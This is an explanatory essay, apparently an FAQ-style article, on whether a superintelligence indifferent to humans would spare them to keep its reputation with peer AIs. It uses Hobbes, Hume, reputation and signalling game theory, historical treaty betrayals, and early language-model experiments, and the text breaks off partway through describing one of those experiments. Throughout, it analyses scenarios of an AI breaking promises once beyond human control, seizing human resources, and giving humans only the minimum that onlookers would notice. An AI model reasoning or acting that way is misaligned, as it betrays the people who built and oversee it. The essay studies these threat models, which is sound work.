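# Would Other AIs Care How a Superintelligence Treats the Humans Who Made It?

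## What is the argument that other AIs would be watching?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the writing on its dangers is about whether engineers could give it goals that include human welfare. Fewer writers have considered the possibility that a superintelligence with no concern for humans, and too powerful for them to punish, might still have a selfish reason to treat them well. It might have such a reason if other powerful AIs exist, see how it treats humans, and decide from that whether to deal with it.

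Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the difficulty with a bargain in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humans can still shut down a young AI that is indifferent to their preferences. They offer to let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to break the promise, because it probably would not value keeping promises for its own sake and nobody could punish it once it had grown.

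Humans often keep promises to people who can do nothing more for them. Yudkowsky and Soares trace this habit to repeated dealings, in which a good reputation attracts partners. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve than a tendency to keep promises only when a long-term reputation was at stake, and people still feel that distaste when acting on it brings them no benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's parameters during training, would produce the same general distaste. An AI could get any benefits of honour by working out, case by case, when a good reputation would be useful.

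In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, two prisoners each face two years in jail. A prisoner who informs on the other takes a year off his own sentence and adds two to his partner's. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, he serves one year and his partner serves four. Informing therefore saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does. When the game is repeated, informing may no longer be the better choice, because the other prisoner can retaliate in the next round. But if both know that the tenth round is the last, informing is the better choice in that round, just as it is in a single game.

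Real dealings seldom have an announced end, but one party sometimes grows so strong that it can be confident the other will never retaliate. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the European powers that drove Native Americans off land reserved for them by treaty. A superintelligence that had outgrown human control would be in its last round with humanity, though it might have many rounds left with others.

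### Hobbes and the promise-breaker

Thomas Hobbes considered a version of this problem in 1651. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he imagines a "Foole" who accepts that people make covenants, or binding promises, and that breaking them is called injustice, but asks why he should not break one whenever it benefits him. The Foole is thinking especially of cases where he would gain enough to ignore other people's power as well as their blame, as he might by seizing a kingdom. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same question about a superintelligence.

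Hobbes's reply rests on how potential allies would treat someone who breaks a covenant, rather than on revenge by the victim. He argues that an act that foreseeably tends to a man's destruction is unreasonable, even if some accident turns it to his advantage. He adds that where no common power keeps people in awe, nobody can hope to survive by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, which gives every potential ally a reason to shut him out. A group would admit him only "by the error of them that receive him", and he cannot sensibly stake his life on other people's errors.

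Stephen Darwall, in lecture notes for the University of Michigan's *Philosophy 433*, reads this as largely an argument about reputation. A man needs others to see him as someone for whom having made a covenant is reason enough to keep it. Reputation in this sense is what others believe about how an agent will act, based on how it has acted.

So the penalty comes from third parties, and the AI version of the argument relies on the same idea. Hobbes's promise-breaker openly declares his principle, and commentators dispute whether the reply also applies to a Foole who keeps quiet and is never found out. The reply also depends heavily on the premise that no one can defend himself alone, since a party strong enough to do without confederates would have little to fear from exclusion. Hobbes answers the case of the usurper by saying that he could not reasonably have expected to succeed, and that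 his success would teach others to take the throne in the same way. The second point returns in arguments about AIs that fear being next.

### Hume and the creatures who cannot hit back

Hobbes insisted that people must treat one another as equals by nature. A century later, David Hume considered a case of extreme inequality in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species living among humans that could reason, but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought humans should treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. The creatures could hold no property against humans: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

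Hume's reason is that rules of justice exist because they are useful. Where one side's power is wholly secure, "no inconvenience ever results" from using it, so restraint serves no purpose. He thought humans plainly had this kind of power over animals. He also observed that Europeans had imagined they had it over Native Americans, and had abandoned both justice and humanity in their treatment of them. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on the same history.

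Humans would be the weak species beside a superintelligence. On Hume's analysis, they could rely only on its kindness, and the hard case is the one in which it has none. The bystander argument challenges his claim that the strong suffer no inconvenience from mistreating the weak. The weak may be unable to make the strong regret it, but a third party might, if it were strong enough to matter and took an interest. Hume's example has no third party, only the creatures and the humans who command them. Elsewhere in the section, he says the boundaries of justice widen to include new partners as separate societies begin to deal with one another, but he does not suggest that those partners would care how each society treats its own weak.

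Philosophers still disagree about what theories of this kind can offer people with nothing to trade. Sugden (2021), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, replies to Peter Vanderschraaf, who holds that an account of justice as mutual advantage is not a proper account of justice if it denies the benefits to people who cannot contribute. Vanderschraaf also uses a constructed example to argue that a society founded on mutual advantage can extend those benefits to them. If he is right, one party's powerlessness does not by itself determine how self-interested neighbours will treat it.

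### The letter to a superintelligence

Writers on AI came to the bystander argument through open letters to machines that don't exist yet. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) traces several earlier attempts. In one, J. Storrs Hall opened his 2007 book *Beyond AI* by urging future AIs to keep the consciences their makers had given them, arguing that a conscience would help them cooperate with other AIs. Turchin's own message is mainly for a "paperclip maximizer", a standard example of an AI that pursues an arbitrary goal with no regard for people. Turchin tells it that it is probably one of several AIs, and that trying to be the only winner would likely make it lose.

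James D. Miller of Smith College took the idea further in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, written with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller and published on the online forum LessWrong in March 2023. The letter addresses the superintelligence directly and mostly assumes that it neither loves nor hates humans but could find another use for their atoms. The letter also invites readers to spread copies so that the text might influence the training data of later systems. The argument about other AIs is in the section on markets, one of about fifteen short sections.

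Miller and colleagues begin with the claim that free markets drove the innovation that probably led to the superintelligence. If it comes to deal with other powerful agents, it may want markets to survive, and markets depend on property rights. Respecting those rights could make its own future assets safer. Other AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AIs with the full range of human intellectual abilities) might see killing off humanity and seizing its possessions as a breach of property rights. They would then trust the superintelligence less, and it would lose some of the benefits of trade. Keeping humans alive could be "a powerful trust signal to prospective collaborators".

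The argument combines two separate ideas. The first is that a superintelligence with assets of its own wants others to respect property, and taking what belongs to humans weakens a rule that protects its own assets. This could be true even if nobody learned anything new about the superintelligence's character. The second is that other AIs may judge its character by how it treats the helpless, and think it a safer partner if it spares them. This could be true even in a world without property.

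Neither is quite Hobbes's argument. The Foole breaks a covenant, whereas the humans in the letter have no agreement with the superintelligence. Hobbes held that there can be no injustice without a prior covenant, and that there is no property without a commonwealth. Other AIs would have to count the taking of human possessions as a breach even though the superintelligence had never promised to leave them alone. The bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares describe fits Hobbes's argument better. The humans would already have done their part by letting the AI grow, and Hobbes says this is one of the conditions under which the other side must keep its word.

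Miller and colleagues propose further audiences elsewhere in the letter, including aliens and the operators of a simulation. They also ask the superintelligence to consider that an AGI aligned with human values may already exist and be hiding from it. Unlike an ordinary trading partner, such an AI would object to the killing of humans for the humans' sake, whatever the killing implied about its own prospects.

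*Epistle to the Successor* reworks the letter and is meant to enter training data and prompt further revisions. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* (undated) recasts the restraint as a general policy toward one's creators, which an artificial superintelligence could follow to show any observers that it is stable and predictable.

### Five links

The bystanders form a peer audience, meaning other AIs that can observe how a superintelligence behaves and whose later dealings with it matter to it. This audience can protect humans only if five conditions are met, and any one of them could fail even if the others held.

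1. Peers exist. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A superintelligence in that position would have no rival able to challenge it, and so no peers. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a future in which several powerful agents coexist and none controls the rest. Reach matters to the definition: on Bostrom's account even a government of the whole Earth would fall short of a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach.

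2. The peers observe the conduct. They have to find out what happened to the humans, and to tell decent treatment from a staged show of it. A breach that nobody discovers costs the breaker no reputation, which is the silent Foole's hope.

3. The peers infer something about how the superintelligence would treat them. Knowing that humans fared badly is not enough. They must also conclude that they are in more danger themselves, even though they may be able to check on the superintelligence or retaliate, as humans cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and dishonest with anyone who looks gullible. A mechanic who watches him cheat a gullible customer has to decide what that implies for his own next purchase.

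4. The peers have no better source of information. A track record is valuable to someone who cannot see inside the other party. Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences might be able to read and understand each other's minds well enough to verify that a promise would hold, and that humans could not take part in this.

5. The peers' trust is worth more than the cost of treating humans well. The cost could be very small. Turchin suggests that one-millionth of an AI's resources would suffice, and reckons that for an AI commanding a galaxy this would still come to the energy of 100,000 stars. The value of trust depends on how much the superintelligence needs from its peers. If Hobbes's premise held among AIs, and none could survive without confederates, it would be enormous.

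Let *p* be the probability that the first four links all hold, *V* the value to the superintelligence of the additional trust it would then earn, and *C* the resources it would use to treat humans well. As an investment in reputation alone, good treatment is worthwhile only if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links has an even chance of holding if the ones before it do. Then *p* is 1/16, and the trust must be worth more than sixteen times *C*. If *C* is one millionth of the AI's resources, as Turchin estimates, the trust must be worth more than sixteen millionths of them, so the AI could still have a reason to treat humans well even if each link is doubtful. But if any of the four is certain to fail, *p* is zero, and reputation gives the AI no reason to treat humans well, however few resources that would take.

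How much a superintelligence would have to give up also depends on what humans want. Turchin's one-millionth would be a great deal by present human standards. The bargain in Yudkowsky and Soares's example requires a significant fraction of the universe, and a superintelligence would need to care far more about its reputation to give up that much.

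## When does treatment of a weak party tell a bystander whom to trust?

A peer AI needs some idea of which kinds of agent would betray humans before it can work out what a betrayal means for its own safety.

Economists treat reputation as this sort of inference. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, give the example of a firm that decides in each period whether to work hard for its customers. If customers already know everything about the firm's interests, a long run of good work gives them no new reason to expect more, because the firm still faces the same choice. Past work matters when customers are unsure what type of firm it is. If they think there is a small chance that the firm always works hard, whatever the profit, good work makes that seem more likely. An ordinary firm then has a reason to work hard so that customers keep thinking it might be that type.

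### Three types of agent

Three types of agent are enough for the bystander argument. A general keeper keeps faith with everyone, including those who cannot punish it. A selective keeper keeps faith only with parties able to check on it or retaliate, like a used-car salesman who is honest only with mechanics. An opportunist breaks faith with anyone whenever it expects to gain more than it would lose to retaliation.

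A peer strong enough to retaliate is safe with both kinds of keeper and in danger from opportunists. Suppose it believes that 20 per cent of superintelligences are general keepers, 50 per cent are selective keepers and 30 per cent are opportunists. It therefore puts its chance of being safe with any one of them at 70 per cent. Then it watches one betray its humans. Assume for now that only general keepers would have spared them. The betrayer must come from the other 80 per cent, and 50 of those 80 are selective keepers, so the peer's estimate of its own safety with the betrayer falls by 7.5 percentage points, to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent.

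If the shares are instead 60 per cent general keepers, 10 per cent selective keepers and 30 per cent opportunists, the peer's trust again starts at 70 per cent, but a betrayal lowers it to 0.1/0.4, or 25 per cent. Selective keepers are rare in this mix, so a betrayer is probably an opportunist, whereas in the 20/50/30 mix it is probably a selective keeper, which is no threat to a strong peer. The loss of trust therefore depends on how common the peer thinks selective keepers are. If *g* is the share of general keepers and *o* the share of opportunists, the betrayal lowers trust by *o* × *g*/(1 − *g*). This is small if general keepers are rare, or if selective keepers greatly outnumber opportunists.

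A peer too weak to retaliate would react more strongly. It is safe only with general keepers, so in the 20/50/30 mix its estimated chance of being safe starts at 20 per cent and drops to zero.

Nobody knows the real shares. *Honorable AI*, an essay on making deals with an AI before it becomes superintelligent, argues that general keepers are a fairly natural kind of mind. Its example is a mind that never lies and can reliably bind its own future conduct. If weaker aliens offer to free this mind in return for a promise, it cannot promise falsely. If it prefers the deal to no deal, it has to make itself into a mind that will keep the promise before it can agree. *Honorable AI* suggests that some living humans would keep such a promise even to very strange aliens, but that most probably would not.

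If general keepers made up only 1 per cent of superintelligences and opportunists still made up 30 per cent, a betrayal would lower a bystander's trust by only about a third of a percentage point. Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar about the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans. Other states would already have thought them less than perfectly trustworthy, so "they had no spotless reputation to lose".

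### What happens when they know they are being watched

So far, each superintelligence has acted as if no one were watching. If only general keepers spare humans, a strong peer will put its trust at 100 per cent for an agent that spares them and 62.5 per cent for one that betrays them. A selective keeper or an opportunist can therefore gain 37.5 points of trust by sparing humans, and will do so if that trust is worth more to it than what it gives up. An opportunist may want the trust most, since it could use it to set up a larger betrayal later. Once all three types spare humans, the peer learns nothing from it, and its trust returns to 70 per cent.

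A signal is useful only if it requires a greater sacrifice from some types than from others, a basic point in the textbook chapter *Signalling*. Sparing humans may be less of a sacrifice for a general keeper, since it wants to keep faith anyway. But if it takes as little as Turchin's one-millionth of an AI's resources, almost any superintelligence could do it. The small sacrifice makes good treatment an attractive investment, but also makes it easy to fake. *Only Time Will Tell* (2020), a paper on signals that build up over time, considers an agent that is committed to some behaviour but cannot prove it, and others that want to pass for it. Either the imitators all keep up the act, or some of them drop out over time. In both cases, observers cannot fully separate the types. Whether an AI could prove its commitment by opening its code to inspection is discussed later.

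Economists call it a pooling equilibrium when every type of actor does the same thing and none would gain by doing otherwise. Humans could survive indefinitely in one where every type of superintelligence spares them, even though its peers would learn nothing about which type it is. But each superintelligence would have to believe that betraying humans would make its peers trust it less, and it is hard to say what peers should conclude from an act that no type is expected to commit.

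Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, explains the difficulty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, divides by the probability of the evidence, so it is undefined if the probability of a betrayal was zero. Rasmusen's example is a university that knows 90 per cent of people would hate its economics PhD and 10 per cent would love it. Nobody applies, because everyone expects a rejection. If an application arrives anyway, the university could treat it as a random mistake and keep its original belief, which game theorists call passive conjectures. It would then reject the applicant, and everyone else would be right not to apply. Or it could reason that someone who hates economics would be worse off applying whatever the university believed, so the applicant must love it. It would then admit the applicant, and people who love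 economics would have reason to apply. This second approach is the intuitive criterion, which Rasmusen credits to Cho and Kreps. *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) developed several such restrictions on what observers may believe after an unexpected act, in order to rule out implausible equilibria.

For superintelligences, the two rules have the opposite effects. Under passive conjectures, peers would treat the destruction of humanity as a random slip, trust would stay at 70 per cent, and nobody would have a reason to keep spending resources on human survival. The intuitive criterion helps sustain the pooling equilibrium. A general keeper would gain nothing from betraying humans, whatever its peers thought, so peers would infer that a betrayer is not a general keeper, and trust would fall to 62.5 per cent. The criterion does not rule out either a selective keeper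 or an opportunist, because both might hope to gain. If peers decided that only an opportunist would take such a risk, trust would fall to zero.

Let *W* be the value to a superintelligence of having its peers' complete trust instead of none, and assume that partial trust is worth a proportionate part of *W*. Let *C* be the value of what the superintelligence gives up by sparing humans. Sparing them is worthwhile if *C* is less than *W* multiplied by the difference in trust between an agent that spares humans and one that betrays them. (That product is the *V* of the earlier inequality, which also allowed for the chance that no peers exist or that none of them is watching.) If everyone spares humans in the 20/50/30 mix, the difference is 7.5 percentage points, so *W* must be more than about thirteen times *C*. In the 60/10/30 mix, the difference is 45 points, so *W* only needs to be a little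 over twice *C*.

If treating the weak party well is too demanding for everyone to keep it up, some of the imitators stop. The table shows this for the 20/50/30 mix, assuming that selective keepers and opportunists value trust equally and are equally likely to stop.

| Cost of sparing humans, as a share of *W* | Who spares them | Trust after sparing | Trust after betrayal | Superintelligences that spare humans |
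|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5% | Everyone | 70% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 15% | General keepers and 37.5% of the rest | 77.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Above 37.5% | General keepers only | 100% | 62.5% | 20% |

Humans do best in the top row, where the peers learn nothing about the superintelligence's character from seeing it spare humans, and worst in the bottom row, where the peers learn the most.

Repeated dealings can make imitation much more attractive. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies a monopolist that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting any one of them costs it more than giving way. If everyone knows this, the monopolist will give way to the last competitor, since no later one is left to deter. It therefore has no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the first. But if the competitors think there is a small chance that the monopolist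 enjoys fighting, an ordinary monopolist will fight early challengers to pass for one that does. Even a chance of one in a thousand can keep competitors out as long as more than ten rounds remain. So general keepers might be very rare and still have many imitators.

But once Kreps and Wilson's monopolist gives way, every competitor knows it is weak and enters the market. By contrast, strong peers would still trust a superintelligence at 62.5 per cent after it had shown that it was not a general keeper. Kreps and Wilson's result applies better to weaker AIs, which are safe only with a general keeper, though their trust may also be worth less. A weak monopolist also stops imitating a strong one near the end of the game, when too few rounds remain to justify the expense. If it cares little enough about future profits, it gives way at the first challenge.

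### Are humans more like trading partners or hens?

The best reason for a superintelligence's peers to give great weight to how it treats humans is that they can learn so little from its other conduct. Among parties that can hurt one another, even an opportunist behaves well most of the time, because it seldom gains from betrayal. A superintelligence's good conduct toward its equals is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat them if they could not retaliate. Humans cannot punish it, so its conduct toward them shows what it does when it is free to choose.

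Strong peers have a practical reason to know this, because they will not be able to check everything either. A bargain between superintelligences might cover events in distant places or work that only one side understands, and in those dealings a selective keeper is no safer than an opportunist. Suppose a peer cannot check one-fifth of its dealings. In the 20/50/30 mix, its chance of being safe in any one dealing is 60 per cent, and falls to 50 per cent after it sees the other side betray humans. If it could check nothing, its chance would fall from 20 per cent to zero, as a weak peer's would.

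Yudkowsky and Soares hold an ethical view that fits this broad reading, though they do not use it to support that reading. They think people owe fair dealing to anything that can talk with them or make its choices depend on theirs, whether or not it is conscious. In a footnote to their discussion of promises, they ask how a human would feel if aliens broke an honest deal because the human was "nonthroopiful". A peer that saw a superintelligence betray humans for lacking a property like that would have to wonder whether it had the property itself.

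Yudkowsky and Soares expect actual AIs to reason more narrowly. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another supplement to their book, they consider whether an AI that stole from humans would look like a thief to other AIs. They think it most likely would not, just as a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't look like a thief to other people. They say AIs could violate human property rights and respect each other's "without any tension or contradiction".

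This goes further than saying that selective keepers are common. The man in the barn may be honest with every person he meets, including those too weak to punish him, and still take the eggs. If peers thought of humans as he thinks of hens, they would expect even a general keeper to take human property. Seeing a superintelligence do so would not rule out any of the three types. Trust would stay at 70 per cent, so the fear of losing it would no longer sustain the pooling equilibrium.

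Hens, however, do not make bargains. In a podcast interview, Filan (2026), *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, says he thinks people do not trade with animals because animals cannot understand an offer. If ants could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he credits to Katja Grace. Mosquitoes might agree to stop biting in exchange for fake blood. Humans can understand offers, even if a superintelligence could make some that they could not understand. Assadi compares them to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who could study Amazon's corporate structure for ten years without understanding it, but whose ice cream Amazon does not take.

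Assadi's host, Daniel Filan, is unconvinced. He suggests that the deals worth making might all be too complicated for humans, as most human deals are for ants. He adds that animals seem to understand, in some sense, that they do not want to die, yet people still kill pigs. Assadi replies that animals do not reciprocate, because they do not respect that wish in others. By this standard, humans who had kept their side of a bargain would have a better claim than pigs to be spared.

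The hen comparison works best against the version of the argument in Miller's letter, where humans have no agreement with the superintelligence and it takes what they own. It is less convincing when humans let a young AI grow in return for a promise. In that case, a peer would see an AI agree to terms that the humans understood, take the benefit and break its promise. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the humans had no way to check the promise when they accepted it, and that a peer would be able to check one.

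This disagreement is partly about how far a reputation spreads. A general reputation carries over from one relationship to all the others, while a partial one affects only dealings of the same kind. Kehoe and Cole (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, work out when this carry-over gives a government a reason to repay its debts. The bystander argument requires a reputation general enough to carry over from a superintelligence's treatment of humans to its dealings with other AIs.

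In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), George Downs and Michael Jones argue that a state's reputation mostly applies to particular kinds of agreement. They say that when a state breaks an agreement, others have reason to doubt it only over agreements that it values no more than the broken one, and only if the same or similar pressures affect how hard they are to keep. All but the newest states therefore have several reputations. If AIs reasoned in the same way, a superintelligence's betrayal of humans would give another AI little reason to distrust it if the superintelligence valued that AI's cooperation far more than the humans'.

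A broken promise is also stronger evidence of untrustworthiness when keeping it would have required little. If a superintelligence would not give up a millionth of its resources to keep its word, it has shown that others can hardly rely on its word when nobody can enforce it. Refusing to hand over a large fraction of the universe is much weaker evidence, since an agent that was reliable in ordinary dealings might also refuse to give up that much.

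### What does the audience want?

The peers discussed so far care about the treatment of humans only as evidence of whether to trust the superintelligence. Others might care about the humans themselves, like the hidden AI aligned with human values in Miller's letter. Such a peer could retaliate for how the superintelligence treated humans even if it were certain that the superintelligence would never cheat it. It would not need to infer anything about character, so the mix of types and the hen comparison would not matter. The superintelligence's calculation is also simpler. It gains by treating humans as such a peer would wish if the probability that the peer exists and finds out, multiplied by the harm the peer could do, exceeds what the superintelligence would give up by treating them that way.

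There is some reason to think such AIs are possible. Assadi says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has a kind of love for humans, and he expects that AIs will probably have something similar, at least at first. Filan objects that this is little evidence about other companies' models, such as Grok or Gemini. Assadi accepts this objection to his forecast but maintains that developers now have the technical ability to produce such an AI. Filan adds that they have only done so with AIs about as intelligent as today's. Peers watching a superintelligence would have to be far more capable, and would have to keep their affection for humans as their capabilities grew.

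Other AIs that don't care about humans want to know whether the superintelligence will keep its agreements with them. They might regard its good treatment of humans as irrelevant to that.

Other AIs might also see good treatment of humans as a waste. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs dividing up resources, each promising not to touch the other's share without negotiating first. Neither needs to declare that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could not put up much of a fight for it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all AIs to strongly prefer this kind of settlement to a "joint hallucination" of human ownership. They compare human property in such a world to a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. They would not try to predict when the revolution would come, but they are fairly sure the city's humans would end up with almost all the power.

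Peers like these see any resource the humans keep as one that no AI can use. A superintelligence that wanted these peers' trust might do better to take resources from the humans and offer the peers a share. Peers that accepted would also have little standing to object to the taking.

### The cheapest convincing act

If a superintelligence spares humans only for its reputation, it has no reason to do more than its audience requires. In Miller's letter, the signal of trustworthiness is "sustaining human life", which could happen in very different conditions. A few thousand people in a sealed habitat might satisfy an audience that checked only whether humans still existed. Supporting them would take far fewer resources than supporting billions of people living as they chose on a planet of their own.

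If the superintelligence had made the humans a promise, the terms would limit how little it could give them without breaking its word. If it promised them a significant fraction of the universe and gave them only a habitat, any peer that knew the terms could see that it had broken the promise. Without a promise, the standard is whatever the peers have come to expect, and every superintelligence that is merely imitating a general keeper will want to meet that standard with as few resources as possible.

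A general keeper that wanted to stand out could treat humans so well that no imitator would follow. Suppose everyone in the 20/50/30 mix provides bare survival and peers trust them all at 70 per cent, so that complete trust would add 30 points. To deter imitators who value trust as much as it does, the general keeper would have to spend at least another 30 per cent of *W* on its humans, which is at least as much as the extra trust is worth to it. The extra spending would therefore make sense only for an agent that also had another reason to want to treat humans well.

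A superintelligence that wants to look trustworthy to its peers must also keep caring for its humans for as long as those peers' opinion matters to it. If it kept them alive for a century and then got rid of them, it would still have betrayed them. If some AIs that only imitate trustworthiness stop caring for their humans over time, a long record of care is better evidence than a short one. But the length of the record doesn't show how well the humans live, and only peers that cared about humans would have much reason to check.

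## What does the evidence show about how peers judge those who betray the weak?

The shares of keepers and opportunists in the last section were invented because no superintelligence exists yet to observe. But strong parties have often betrayed weak ones while others watched. States have broken treaties with peoples who could not enforce them, and researchers have staged smaller betrayals in experiments, first with people and recently with language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.

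### Broken treaties

The removal of the Cherokees resembles the bargain with a young AI more closely than most conquests do, because the United States had made treaties with them. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy toward the tribes with Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson wanted the tribes to give up hunting for modern farming, which needs much less land. Assadi tells Filan in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that they might then have needed only a tenth of what they held. Settlers could have the rest through a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokees did take up modern farming and a system of government similar to the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Jackson broke the treaties and sent the Cherokees and other tribes to what is now Oklahoma.

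Assadi thinks the removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes then found it much harder to take American offers seriously, and the Indian Wars became worse and more expensive. This is plausible, but he tells Filan that he is no expert on the period, and he does not name a negotiation that failed because of the removal. Tribes farther west may have distrusted the American government because of their own dealings with it.

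Even if Assadi is right, the observers who learned the lesson were other weak parties who faced the same government and likely wanted the same protection from it. There is much less evidence that equals cared. In 1842, four years after soldiers forced the Cherokees west, Britain signed a treaty with the United States that settled the disputed border of Maine. One treaty doesn't prove that the removal did no harm to American relations with Britain, which, unlike the Cherokees, had a navy to defend its interests. But neither Assadi nor Yudkowsky and Soares name a European government that trusted the United States less because of the removal. This fits Downs and Jones's view that a state has several reputations, since the United States could have had a terrible reputation among the tribes and a tolerable one among empires.

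Yudkowsky and Soares cite the broken treaties as evidence that human honour often fails when one side is much stronger. They acknowledge that some European factions mostly kept their deals with tribes, and that some of those tribes still exist. They suggest that the leaders who broke their word may have felt nothing about betraying strangers who could no longer threaten them. Other European governments, which had colonies too, may have cared just as little about those betrayals. A peer AI that had already disposed of its own humans might likewise care little about how another AI treated the humans who made it.

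The analogy is imperfect in a way that favours the bystander argument. Jackson reversed Jefferson's policy, and a foreign government could hope that a later president would reverse Jackson's. Elections don't replace a superintelligence, so if its goals are stable, its conduct toward humans is better evidence of what it will do next than one administration's conduct is of what a country will do.

The East India Company is harder to reconcile with Assadi's view that betrayal frightens off other weak parties. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that in the eighteenth century the Company helped Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, become Nawab, the ruler of Bengal. Not long afterwards, the Company ruled Bengal itself. Other Indian princes could see what had happened to the Company's ally, yet the ruler of Hyderabad signed an alliance with the Company in 1798, about four decades after Mir Jafar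 came to power. Hyderabad's royal family fared fairly well under the British and kept its lands until 1948. A weak party may deal with a known betrayer because its other options look worse, and a superintelligence might similarly get what it wanted from weaker AIs without their trust.

Assadi also points out that conquerors rarely take everything. The Spanish made members of the Aztec royal family nobles because people were already used to obeying them. When the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. These conquerors held back because the conquered were useful to them, whether or not anyone was watching. A superintelligence that had no use for human labour would not have this reason to hold back.

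Tasmania is the closest historical match for the case in Miller's letter, where the humans have no agreement with the superintelligence. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no Tasmanian government to negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians in a brief colonial war and removed the rest to a penal colony, where they gradually died out, though people of mixed descent survive. Assadi considers this the most plausible example of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out. He reports no harm to Britain's standing with other powers. Britain had made no treaty with the Tasmanians, so other governments had no broken promise to hold against it, and they probably did not think anyone could owe the Tasmanians anything.

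### People who watch other people

Unlike historical cases, experiments can separate distrust from fear, convenience and prejudice, at least for small sums. Many use the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The two never meet again, so the recipient can neither repay the donor nor take revenge.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) summarises work on how reputation can lead selfish players to give when they otherwise never would. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave each player an image score, which goes up when the player helps someone and down when the player refuses. If donors help only recipients whose score is high enough, a player who refuses to help will be refused by future donors. This strategy can withstand free riders if *q* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the probability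 that a donor knows the recipient's score, *b* is what the recipient gains and *c* is what the donor gives up. If *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, donors need to know the score more than a quarter of the time. In laboratory experiments, people give more readily to those who have given to others, a pattern known as indirect reciprocity.

This setup resembles a small peer audience, because a recipient who is refused cannot retaliate, yet the donor is still worse off for refusing. But the roles rotate, and every onlooker will soon be a recipient. An onlooker who sees a donor refuse someone therefore learns how that donor treats people like the onlooker. In a society of superintelligences, humans would always be recipients, so a peer could watch them go without help and never expect to be in their position.

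Image scoring also has a flaw, because a player who refuses to help a known free rider loses points, just as a free rider would. Players who help everybody therefore do as well as those who check, and once enough players have stopped checking, free riding becomes advantageous again. In later models, players judge a refusal partly by who was refused. If every player is in either good or bad standing, eight kinds of rule can keep cooperation stable, and under all eight a player in good standing can refuse someone in bad standing and keep their good standing.

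Peers that followed such a rule would want to know whether the humans deserved to be mistreated. If humans had a record of cheating AIs, or the superintelligence could persuade its peers that they did, it could mistreat humans without harming its reputation. Humans have already started such a record. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, around mid-2024 ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and some users promised the money without intending to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this on ethical grounds and think people should not make promises to AIs that they don't intend to keep, even for research.

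In experiments published in 2016, Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people put more trust in a partner who had agreed to help someone without first checking how much it would cost. A superintelligence that spares humans for the sake of its reputation has done this kind of checking, so it may earn less trust by sparing them. In another set of experiments from the same year, people put more trust in those who had paid to punish a stranger for being selfish to a third person, and the punishers were in fact more trustworthy. A peer that cared nothing for humans might therefore gain trust by punishing whoever betrayed them, but only if its own audience regarded harming humans as an offence.

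The victims in these experiments were fellow participants. They were only mildly weak, in that they couldn't hit back in one round of a game, and nobody in the room thought of them as lesser creatures. The experiments didn't test how much people would distrust someone for cheating a member of a group they despised. The treatment of the Cherokees suggests they would distrust the cheater less.

### Do language models keep track of reputations?

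Vallinder and Hughes had language models play the donation game. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds, without knowing how many there will be. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. Before deciding, the donor sees what share of its own resources the recipient gave away when it was last a donor, how generous that earlier partner had been, and so on for up to three rounds. The six richest agents then survive, and six new ones write their strategies after reading the survivors'. The process runs for ten generations.

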